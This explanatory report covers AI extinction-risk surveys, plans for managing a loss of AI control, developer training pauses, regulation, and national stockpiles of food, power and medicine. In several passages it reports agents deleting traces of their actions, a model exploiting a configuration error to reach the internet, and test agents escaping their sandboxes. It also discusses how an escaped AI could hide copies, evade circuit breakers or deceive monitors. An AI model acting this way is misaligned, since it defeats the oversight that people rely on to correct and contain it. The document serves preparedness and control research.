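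The median answer was 5% for the first two questions and 10% for the third. This is inconsistent, because a disaster caused by an inability to control AI cannot be more likely than a disaster caused by AI in any way. Naming a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Respondents also tend to choose round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

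Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes many headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts says literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability. IFLScience called the 5% a mean, but the mean for the general question was 16.2%. A minority of researchers gave very large figures, which raised the mean far above the median.

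AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about 10% of those invited replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 people. The median answer to the general question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. Respondents were split on which pace of development would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing a faster one and 34% a slower one.

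Those answers predate the Hugging Face attack by a year and a half. In a newer poll, from October 2026, the website Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether a self-improving AI could be a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found this very plausible and another 33% somewhat plausible. The sample is small and the respondents did not give probabilities, so the poll doesn't establish whether the median estimate has moved again.

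A survey's result also depends on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event on existential risk answered a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' general question. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times the researchers' figure in 2023. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

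AI Impacts tried to avoid this problem by not mentioning risk in its invitation and by paying people to take part. The best evidence that this worked is that in 2023, respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. But the sample includes only people who publish, and Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less, are probably under-represented. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may also include too many people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

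### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 experts on various global risks and 89 superforecasters. Participants made their own forecasts, then joined teams and tried to persuade one another. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, a much narrower event than the one in AI Impacts' question. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.1%.

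Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the estimates of people who study AI risk and those of superforecasters. Each group had some reason to distrust the other. Many people study AI risk because they already believe it is serious. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next year or two, and they often knew little about AI.

In a follow-up published in 2024, the institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group, all of them experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. When they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, the worried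 group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do such harm and how bad it would be, rather than whether AI could be dangerous.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction the way they can check weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, anyone can count how many were wet. Human extinction has never happened, and nobody would be left to record it. Reaching 2100 safely would be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better, because it would favour someone who had put the risk at 5% over someone who had put it at 50% by less than two to one.

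Estimates for such unfamiliar events can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. AI Impacts describes an experiment by the tournament's organisers in which people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that this result has been found only once, and that someone who believed the risk was one in a million would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a reasonable defence of the researchers' answers, but the experiment still suggests that many people have no settled estimate.

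Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The biosecurity forecasters made the same mistake when they expected AI to match expert virologists only after 2030. In AI Impacts' surveys, the year by which researchers saw an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest one. Nobody can say which date was closest, because that milestone has not arrived, but every revision has moved the date earlier.

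Forecasters who underestimate AI progress do not necessarily underestimate the danger, because predicting what AI can do is different from predicting whether people will control it. Faster progress does leave less time to make AI safe, which is a good reason to trust the superforecasters' very low figures less. But between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved 14 years closer while the median risk stayed at 5%. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's short-term questions in 2025, it found that the more accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the others.

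Agreement between estimates does little to support them if they share a source. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers put AI Impacts' general question to a wide range of general-purpose AI models in November 2026 and collected 3,220 valid answers. The models' estimate of 10% matches the newest human median, but the models learned from text in which people discuss these surveys, so the match adds almost no support for the figure.

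### What a rough estimate is good for

AI Impacts argues that governments cannot avoid guessing at a technology's dangers, because any decision to speed it up or regulate it assumes something about them. A rough estimate can be enough if most of the plausible range would lead to the same decision.

Suppose a safety programme costs $100 billion and reduces the risk that AI kills all eight billion people by one-hundredth of its current level. If the tournament experts' estimate of 3% is right, the programme would prevent an expected 2.4 million deaths, at about $42,000 each. If the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is right, it would cost about $330,000 per death prevented. In 2023, the US Department of Transportation considered preventing one death worth about $13 million, so the programme would be worthwhile on either estimate. It would roughly break even if the risk were 0.01%. The experts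 and superforecasters could therefore agree to fund it even though they disagree about the risk.

The programme's effect is the weakest figure in this example. Surveys of the overall risk don't include questions about how much any particular measure would reduce it. If the programme removed only one ten-thousandth of the risk, the cost per death prevented would be $4.2 million on the experts' estimate and $33 million on the superforecasters', and the disagreement between the two groups would matter again.

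Calculations that separate the steps are more useful for choosing between measures, even when their totals are unreliable. Halving any of Carlsmith's six probabilities halves the product, so money should go to whichever is cheapest to reduce. Safety research could reduce the third, and better monitoring and faster shutdowns could reduce the fourth and fifth. Reducing the first two would mean holding back the technology or the demand for it. The sixth is a value judgement, which spending cannot change.

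## Preventing and stopping a loss of control

Faster shutdowns can reduce the danger only if someone notices the emergency, has the authority to act and is willing to use it. Gruetzemacher (2026) points out in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that AI safety research has concentrated on preventing a loss of control and has paid little attention to what people should do once one begins. He takes his steps for responding from ordinary computer security: detecting an incident, verifying it, containing it, removing the threat and recovering.

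His response plan covers cases where people can regain control, though only with extreme losses. No response plan would help if regaining control were impossible, so he wants governments to act in advance to make such cases less likely.

### Noticing the emergency and confirming it

A loss of control might go unnoticed at first. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, expects it to come gradually and then suddenly (*Q&A*, 2026). OpenAI took a week to connect the Hugging Face attack with its own test, although the victim had already noticed the attack.

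Officials also need to agree on what counts as a loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, grades incidents by severity and duration. Jess Whittlestone and a co-author at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, instead look for three conditions: the system is pursuing something nobody wanted, it resists correction, and it has enough power to matter. This approach could identify an emergency before anyone has been hurt.

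Verification is difficult because real emergencies are rare. Suppose an emergency happens on one day in 10,000, and a warning system catches 99% of emergencies but raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. Only about 1% of its alarms will be real. If a second, equally accurate check confirmed an alarm, the chance that it was real would rise to about 50%, provided the two checks' mistakes were independent, but an AI system that was trying to hide might deceive both.

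Checking also takes time. If an escaped system doubled its number of copies every six hours, there would be 16 times as many after a day spent confirming the alarm. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule is sensible for a company's own experiments, which it can restart, but a government that applied it to the power grid would cause needless blackouts.

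### Automatic stops and human decisions

Gruetzemacher divides the cases that people can still manage into accidental and adversarial ones. In an accidental case, no AI system is trying to defeat anyone. For example, many trading agents might react to one another so quickly that they drain a market of money before people can intervene. Disconnecting the agents would end the problem, so he recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. American stock exchanges have one that stops all trading for 15 minutes when the main share index falls 7% in a day. It was triggered four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time.

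A circuit breaker should leave the system disconnected if the breaker itself fails. OpenAI has built one on this principle for its research. Mint's *How OpenAI’s New Control Room Will Monitor AI Safety Risk* reports that the breaker can end a job and block further requests to the model, and that the model's outputs stop by default if Control Room breaks down.

An AI system that is deliberately working against human control could learn what triggers a circuit breaker and avoid it, or wait for the reset. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends a planned series of increasingly severe measures, an idea he takes from nuclear strategy. More senior people would have to authorise each step, and it would stay in force until they had verified that it was safe to relax it.

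The division is useful for planning but may be hard to apply in the first hours. The Hugging Face agents were chasing high scores, which looks like an accident, but many also deleted traces of their actions. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he does not explain how responders would tell the two kinds apart. He also counts gradual disempowerment as accidental, but a circuit breaker is poorly suited to it because there might be no sudden change to trigger one.

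Circuit breakers need little new authority, since companies and regulators already use similar devices. Ordering a national shutdown is a much larger decision. A 1934 US law lets the president close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one, but it was not written for an escaped AI system. RAND has rehearsed such decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers and had to recommend a response.

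Several groups have urged governments to settle these questions in advance. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how well the US federal government could detect and respond to threats including a loss of control. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), emphasises coordination between governments and developers. The think tank CNAS (2025) argued that preparation was still necessary even though the Trump administration preferred innovation to regulation. CLTR has studied gaps in the British government's arrangements.

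In April 2025 China's President Xi Jinping called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds that the safety policies of leading AI companies fit the early phases of China's emergency framework well. Those policies mostly concern testing and precautions before release, so they offer less guidance for after an AI system has escaped.

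### The cost of containment

Containment means cutting an AI system off from what it needs to operate: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Gruetzemacher sorts the measures into three classes:

| Class | What people would restrict or shut down | Harm from the measures themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Limited |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, parts of the internet, robots | Economic damage and broken supply chains |
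| 2 | Electricity and production over wide areas | Loss of food, water and medical care, probably affecting billions |

He suggests using a class of measures once the expected damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the measures would do. Suppose that shutting down a country's electricity would kill 500,000 people, while a hostile AI system would kill 20 million if nobody stopped it. If the shutdown were certain to work, it would save lives on average whenever the chance that the threat was real exceeded 2.5%. If it had a 50% chance of working, the threshold would be 5%.

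Leaders might hesitate well beyond that point. The shutdown would certainly kill people, and everyone would know who had ordered it. If it succeeded, nobody could prove that the 20 million had been in danger.

Preparation would change the choice by reducing the harm from a shutdown. If stored supplies and backup power cut the deaths from 500,000 to 50,000, the threshold would fall from 2.5% to 0.25%. Leaders could then act on weaker evidence, and therefore sooner. Gruetzemacher expects early action to be much less disruptive, because a capable system that has just escaped still depends on computers that people can identify. If a government hesitated for days, it might need Class 2 measures against a system that Class 0 measures would have stopped earlier.

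A low threshold could lead leaders to black out a country on little more than a rumour. The same arithmetic would justify the original, unprepared shutdown if there were about a 1 in 16,000 chance that the AI system would kill all eight billion people. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before anyone uses Class 2 measures, but he admits that it may be impossible to reach quickly. His framework does not resolve this conflict. The best way to avoid it is to have milder measures ready that work early.

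Containment might also fail if the system had spread abroad. Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction, has examined three ways to stop a rogue AI system worldwide: shutting down the internet, disabling electronics with nuclear explosions high above the Earth, and using specialised AI systems against it. He concluded that shutting down the whole internet would be particularly difficult. A partial shutdown could still disrupt the system, but copies would probably keep spreading elsewhere. A country that wanted to go further would need other governments' help or have to violate their sovereignty.

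Governments could make control easier to regain by changing equipment in advance. Robots could have hardware that stops them working unless they regularly receive a coded authorisation from people. Power stations could have physical shutdown switches that could not be bypassed over a network. Gruetzemacher draws these proposals partly from work by Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater, also at RAND, who argue that even a superintelligence could not escape certain physical and mathematical limits and would have to resort to less reliable methods, such as persuading people to help.

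This is a promising approach, but real equipment may not behave as the mathematics assumes. Gruetzemacher's examples assume that systems secure today would stay secure against a superintelligence, but AI agents already find previously unknown flaws in widely used software. A shutdown switch also gives a terrorist or a corrupt official a new way to cause a blackout, so Gruetzemacher would require two people to take part in restarting the power.

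He adds that good preparation might deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, because the system would be less certain of success. But he notes that a system that expected its developers to replace it soon might take large risks anyway. The case for preparation therefore does not depend on deterrence.

### Removing the system and restoring services

A contained AI system may still be dangerous. It might have hidden parts of itself on thousands of household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the parts when people lift the network restrictions. If responders restored the network too early, they would have to contain the system again, after it had learned from its first attempt.

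Vermeer has proposed AI systems that would hunt a rogue system, and others that would multiply and compete with it for computing power. Both ideas are untested. Gruetzemacher warns that the hunter might need as much freedom as the system it was hunting, which would create a second system to control. The surest method is to replace the affected computers and networks before reconnecting anything, but this could take years. After an accident, engineers may only need to switch off the mechanism that let the agents coordinate, then restart the machines in a restricted mode while checking them.

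The pressure to reconnect would grow as shortages worsened, so better-supplied countries could be more thorough before reconnecting. Gruetzemacher also judges recovery by whether people keep their freedom to choose what happens next. By that standard, restoring the electricity would not be enough if an emergency government kept its special powers.

### Whether developers can stop their own work

Stopping at an early stage is cheapest, and in 2026 the two leading developers showed that they could do it for short periods.

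| Developer | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning for the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Security testing by AI agents | 11 days |
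| Anthropic, from November | Early training of its next model | Smaller internal research | At least six weeks |

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also stopped its leading models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then decided case by case what could restart. It said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays". The largest run stayed on hold until 28 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said that as well as responding to the attack, the new safety measures were part of a broader tightening of standards as its models grew more capable.

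OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, ending its second pause, which followed an incident on 20 September in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that agents used to test security had meanwhile found ways to escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI says it has closed these escape routes.

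The public did not learn of the restart until 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. So the company decided when to stop, what counted as safe enough and when to start again.

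Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, from November to January. This was a precaution, and no incident prompted it. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the company said it would wait longer if its security and alignment were not good enough by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving models to making them safer, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for part of the delay.

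Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market less than two weeks before the announcement, so it had new shareholders to satisfy. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic will wait only 14 days before using a new leading model to help build its successors, although its chief executive, Amodei, thinks 60 to 90 days would be right.

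These pauses are good evidence that a company can stop dangerous work for days or weeks when it controls the computers and the models do not resist, but weak evidence that it would stop for a year, or while a rival was overtaking it.

### The case for slowing down, and the objections

The main argument for slowing down is that people need time to make AI systems safe before those systems take over the research. Amodei regards a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). He wants a federal law requiring risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

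A fixed waiting period would slow AI development more as research sped up. If a new model took 120 days to build, waiting 14 days before using it would lengthen each cycle by about 12%. If AI systems cut the building time to a week, the same wait would triple the cycle and reduce the number of generations from 52 a year to about 17. A 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year. But Anthropic's rule applies only to its own models, and the company itself judges which of them advance the frontier.

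On the same day, OpenAI proposed a different limit, on how far AI could surpass people. Developers could pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) explains that OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to calculate but may miss much of the danger, because later training and access to tools can make a model far more capable without improving its predictions.

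Rivalry is the most common objection to slowing down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. A rule that bound every company would remove this disadvantage among American companies. In September Altman suggested to staff that companies could voluntarily pause together, though Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that rivals might not agree. Trump rejects slowing down because he wants to keep America's lead over China.

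Weak security complicates that argument, because theft could erase a slower company's lead, as Christiano fears. But racing ahead with poor security would give thieves more advanced models to steal. Anthropic is using much of its delay to protect its models, so in this case slowing down and staying ahead may require the same work.

Delay could also mean that more people die. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that smarter AI is already helping to find treatments and defend against cyberattacks. If future models would save a million lives a year, a six-month delay would lead to 500,000 more deaths. The delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of AI killing all eight billion people by 0.01 percentage points, which would save 800,000 lives on average. Nobody knows whether a delay would achieve that, and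 it would not if companies spent the time as they would have anyway. Doctors and security teams could keep using existing models during a pause in building new ones, which would reduce the number of deaths.

Legislation may take too long. Nearly three years passed between the release of ChatGPT and California's first law on the most advanced models. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* used this example to criticise Amodei's earlier preference for transparency rules first and binding ones later. His November proposals are closer to what his critics wanted, though Congress would still have to pass them.

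### What governments have in place

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, order their developers to reduce serious risks, restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its code of practice for developers covers loss of control, as Apollo Research has noted. But withdrawing a product does little to stop a system that escapes during training in another country. In July the EU also postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that helps run critical infrastructure, until at least December 2027.

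California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a general deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Neither law lets officials order a company to stop training. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would address loss of control nationally, but Lotz reports that states have led AI regulation so far and that Washington is still arguing over whether federal law should override state laws. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

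On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor might discover that a company had ignored its own safety rules, but would need help from regulators or the board to make the company follow them.

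Trump and Xi agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, and the United States announced a channel for reporting incidents. Another exchange is due by November. In an emergency, such a channel could help each government tell an escaped AI system from a deliberate attack by the other. Confusing the two could do more harm than the incident itself, because both countries have nuclear weapons. Sharing information would not be enough to contain a system running in both countries. Gruetzemacher wants governments to negotiate in advance how they would shut down data centres at the same time and separate their networks.

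An international body like the one scientists called for in October 2026 could give more countries a place to negotiate this. It might achieve about as much as the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can visit nuclear sites and report violations but cannot force a country to comply. The UN Security Council can pass a resolution to force compliance, but any permanent member can veto it. The United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, both have that veto.

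## Keeping food, power and medicine available in an emergency

Stockpiles and repair plans can reduce the number of people who would die in a shutdown, which lets leaders order one sooner. They would also help after a cyberattack or a storm. When a hospital loses mains electricity, for example, its generator takes over, staff postpone routine operations to save fuel for intensive care, and engineers reconnect the building when the grid returns. The generator works equally well whatever caused the blackout, but engineers need to know whether an attacker is still inside the system before they reconnect it.

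### Adapting society to AI

Most AI safety measures change what AI systems can do or who can use them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that societies also need to reduce the harm a given capability does once people have it. The paper calls this adaptation and divides it into avoidance, defence and remedy.

Avoidance makes a cyberattack on a power grid harder to attempt or easier to punish, for example through agreements between countries to bring hackers to justice. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, as when companies share information about threats. Remedy limits the damage after an attack succeeds, through spare equipment, rapid repair plans and compensation, and food stores and backup power mostly belong in this category.

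Bernardi and colleagues expect restrictions on AI developers to become less effective as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, an early language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. This argument is weaker for the newest capabilities, which only a few companies have at first. But their lead may last only months, and a country can take years to build up emergency stores.

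Talk of resilience can also make the spread of AI seem inevitable and leave everyone else to cope with it. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and notes that technology companies have used the word "resilience" when opposing regulation. It also cites the argument that too little preparation happens without government help because the benefits are spread so widely that no single organisation gains enough to pay for it.

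### Measuring how ready a country is

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to measure a country's readiness for a particular AI risk. They sort the evidence into three groups:

| Group | What it covers | Example for cyberattacks | Example for biological attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make harm more likely | Reliance on digital services | Poor public health |
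| Coping capacity | Resources for the immediate aftermath | Available security specialists | Stockpiles of medicines |
| Adaptive capacity | Policies that reduce the risk over years | Training of future specialists | Screening of DNA orders |

An assessor would choose measurable indicators for each group and fill them in from public data, questionnaires or expert judgement. Gandhi and colleagues tried this for Australia and found several possible improvements, including larger medical stockpiles and a stronger cybersecurity workforce. They did not give the country an overall score, partly because nobody has defined how much preparation would be enough. Many of their sources were international rankings, and Australia could rank above other countries and still be unprepared.

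Rankings can also be misleading. One of the sources for Australia was the Global Health Security Index, whose 2019 edition rated the United States and the United Kingdom the two best-prepared countries in the world. Both later had many deaths from COVID-19. A study that adjusted for differences in age and reporting found that countries with higher scores generally did better, but the United States was still an exception. Drills would provide more direct evidence, for example by measuring how many hours a hospital can run without mains electricity.

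Gandhi and colleagues considered loss of control but left it out because researchers had not defined it well enough to assess a society's capacity to deal with it. Simons and colleagues have since adapted the framework to companies that supply AI agents. In their version, a company increases society's vulnerability when its agents become part of critical infrastructure, and adds to society's coping capacity when it gives customers tools to notice failures quickly. They tried the method on Microsoft's public documents, which can show what the company offers but not how well it would work in an emergency.

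### Power, water and hospitals

In a total blackout, lifts and traffic lights stop at once, and mobile networks fail as their batteries run down. The British government requires that, by the end of 2026, the electricity system operator can restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. British network companies aim to give important substations 72 hours of backup power. Engineers therefore have to reconnect those substations within three days or bring more fuel.

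Backup power for mobile phone networks is expensive. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, estimated in 2023 that giving every mobile phone site one hour of it would cost between £0.9 billion and £1.8 billion, or about £13 to £26 per resident. An hour would cover a brief fault but not the second day of a national restart, so emergency services need radios with a longer-lasting supply.

Tap water usually keeps flowing for some hours after the pumps lose power, because water towers and hilltop reservoirs still hold some. Germany has about 5,200 emergency wells that do not depend on the public network, and its rules allow 15 litres per person per day. If the whole population relied on these wells, each would have to supply about 16,000 people on average, or almost three litres every second, which is more than a hand pump could deliver. The wells are therefore better suited to a city that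 has lost its supply than to a whole country.

Manual control can keep the ordinary water supply running if the pumps still have power. In November 2023, hackers took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, but staff switched to manual operation and customers did not lose their water. As in Ukraine in 2015, this depended on staff who could still run the equipment by hand, so utilities that automate their pumps need to keep training people to operate them manually.

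Hospitals can lose their computers even when they have electricity. In May 2021 criminals hacked Ireland's health service, which shut down all its computer systems to contain the damage. Doctors went back to pen and paper and cancelled many appointments. Full recovery took about four months, and the health service expected to spend at least €100 million. Hospitals can prepare for losing their computers by printing essential records regularly and rehearsing how to work without them. In the United States, the main organisation that accredits hospitals expects them to plan for four days without outside help, but does not require them to store four days' supplies.

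### Fuel, food and medicine

Filling stations need electricity to pump fuel, so in a power cut a country may have plenty of fuel that nobody can use. Since 2006 Florida has required new filling stations to have the wiring to run their pumps and payment equipment from a generator. Switzerland makes importers store enough petrol, diesel and heating oil for about four and a half months. The importers recover the cost through a charge on imports. In recent years the whole system, which also covers food and medicines, has cost less than 20 Swiss francs per resident a year.

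Batteries can replace some generators. Dog Shirt Daily's *Kyiv in Darkness* describes a Ukrainian school with 53 pupils that could no longer afford to run a diesel generator constantly. Batteries, equipment to connect them and partitions for a basement were expected to cost about $10,000, or roughly $190 per pupil. Batteries suit Kyiv's power cuts because the electricity comes back often enough to recharge them. In a blackout lasting weeks, the school would also need solar panels or fuel.

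Food would run short in shops first. PJ Media's *33 Countries Are Telling Their Citizens to Stockpile Supplies As Threats Multiply* (2026) says that American shops, warehouses and commercial supply chains hold enough food to meet normal demand for between a few days and two weeks. Panic buying would use it up faster. If half the customers of a shop with six days' stock bought three times as much as usual, the shop would run out in three days.

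Norway began rebuilding its grain reserve in 2024 and aims to have 82,500 tonnes by 2029. This costs 63 million kroner a year, or about 11 kroner (roughly a dollar) per resident. The government describes the planned reserve as enough for three months, which works out to about 160 grams per person per day, or roughly a quarter of the energy an adult needs. People would have to get the rest from other food, and mills and bakeries would need power to turn the grain into bread.

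A longer emergency would require growing food without the usual supplies. Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a worldwide loss of electricity and industry would reduce yields of major crops by 15–37% in the first year, and by 35–48% once farmers had used up their fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. Livestock eat about a third of the world's cereals, so people could make up much of the loss by eating that grain instead, but moving it to cities would be difficult because lorries and trains would also be short of fuel.

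Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson studied how Palmerston North, a New Zealand city of about 90,000 people, could feed itself if trade stopped. They calculated that gardens and parks could feed about a fifth of the population. Feeding the rest would take about 1,140 hectares of nearby farmland, plus 110 hectares of crops to make fuel for the farm machinery. These figures come from a calculation rather than a trial. Feeding a much larger or drier city this way would be harder. Gruetzemacher writes that no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. Norway and Switzerland have ordinary reserves, but those would run out before a long emergency ended.

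Medicine shortages would endanger some patients within days. People with diabetes may have insulin at home, but most kinds last only about four weeks outside a refrigerator. Pharmacies might also be unable to access electronic prescriptions. Finland requires manufacturers, importers and some health services to keep between three and ten months' supply of important medicines. Companies have to keep using and replacing these stocks before they expire. Finland pays for its emergency reserves partly through a charge on electricity, which for many years was 0.013 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 65 cents a year for a household using 5,000 kilowatt-hours.

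### Payments and government

Card payments normally fail when a shop cannot contact the customer's bank. Sweden's central bank agreed with banks, card companies and retailers to make it possible by July 2026 to buy food, medicine and fuel with offline card payments during interruptions of up to seven days. The shop's terminal checks the card itself, stores the payment and sends it to the bank later. Offline systems limit how much people can spend because someone has to bear the loss if the customer doesn't have the money. The terminal still needs electricity, which is one reason to keep some cash.

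A government can lose its records and communications even if all its ministers are safe. Ukraine's parliament changed the law a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 so that the state could store its data with foreign cloud companies. Copies abroad protected the records from missiles. Against AI-assisted cyberattacks, a government would also need an offline copy, because the same attack might reach both its own computers and the cloud company's.

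Somebody must also have the legal authority to make decisions. If Germany's parliament cannot meet during an armed attack, a committee of 48 members can pass laws in its place. It cannot change the constitution, and its laws expire no later than six months after the emergency ends. Such limits make it harder for a small group to use a crisis to keep power. But if an AI system disabled the country without an armed attack, the legal conditions for using the committee might not be met. Gruetzemacher is sceptical of American plans for the survival of government, and says the public cannot tell whether plans for essential services would work across the whole country.

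### What households can store

Sweden's government advises people to be able to manage without outside help for at least a week. A brochure it sent to every household in late 2024 recommends food that needs little cooking, a way to keep warm, a battery-powered radio, cash and three litres of water per adult per day. Britain advises households to keep nine litres of bottled water and three days' food, according to PJ Media. Nine litres would last one adult three days at the Swedish rate, so a family would need several times as much.

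In an open letter of 26 November 2026, Nikola Jurkovic advised his family to keep about two weeks of food and water, and some cash in case online banking failed. Business Today's *AI researcher warns 2027 could be worse than Covid* (2026) identifies him as a researcher at METR. According to Webdunia's *2027 में कोविड से भी बड़ा संकट ला सकता है AI*, he thinks an AI-related event in 2027 could be far more disruptive than COVID-19. He estimated a 5% to 20% chance that his family would be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of that year because AI had taken over or had badly disrupted their lives.

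The advice is sensible even for someone who thinks that estimate is far too high. Emergency officials in Washington state already recommend two weeks' supplies because of earthquake risk. Two weeks' water for a family of four, at three litres each per day, weighs 168 kilograms, which is manageable in a house but awkward in a small flat. The Dutch central bank suggests keeping €70 in cash per adult and €30 per child for three days. At that rate, two adults and two children would need about €930 for two weeks, which many families cannot spare.

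Households that store supplies also help those that cannot afford to. If 60% of a city of 100,000 people can feed themselves for a week, the authorities only have to feed the other 40,000 that week. Storing food works best if people buy a little extra at a time over several months, because a rush to the shops would cause shortages. Prescription medicine is harder to store because doctors and insurers often limit how much a patient can have at once.

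### Which AI-driven shocks these measures address

| Shock | How the preparations would help | What they would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack or accidental failure | People could live on stores while engineers restored services | An attacker might strike again |
| Shutdown to contain an AI system | Fewer people would die, so leaders could act earlier | Someone would still have to remove the system |
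| Engineered pandemic | People could stay at home for longer, and hospitals would have more supplies | Detection, protective equipment and vaccines |
| Mass unemployment or a financial crash | Stores would cover a brief interruption | People would still need an income |
| Gradual loss of influence | Manual skills would keep some work in human hands | People could still lose their political and economic power |
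| AI takeover | People could hold out while it was still possible to regain control | Stores could not reverse a permanent loss |

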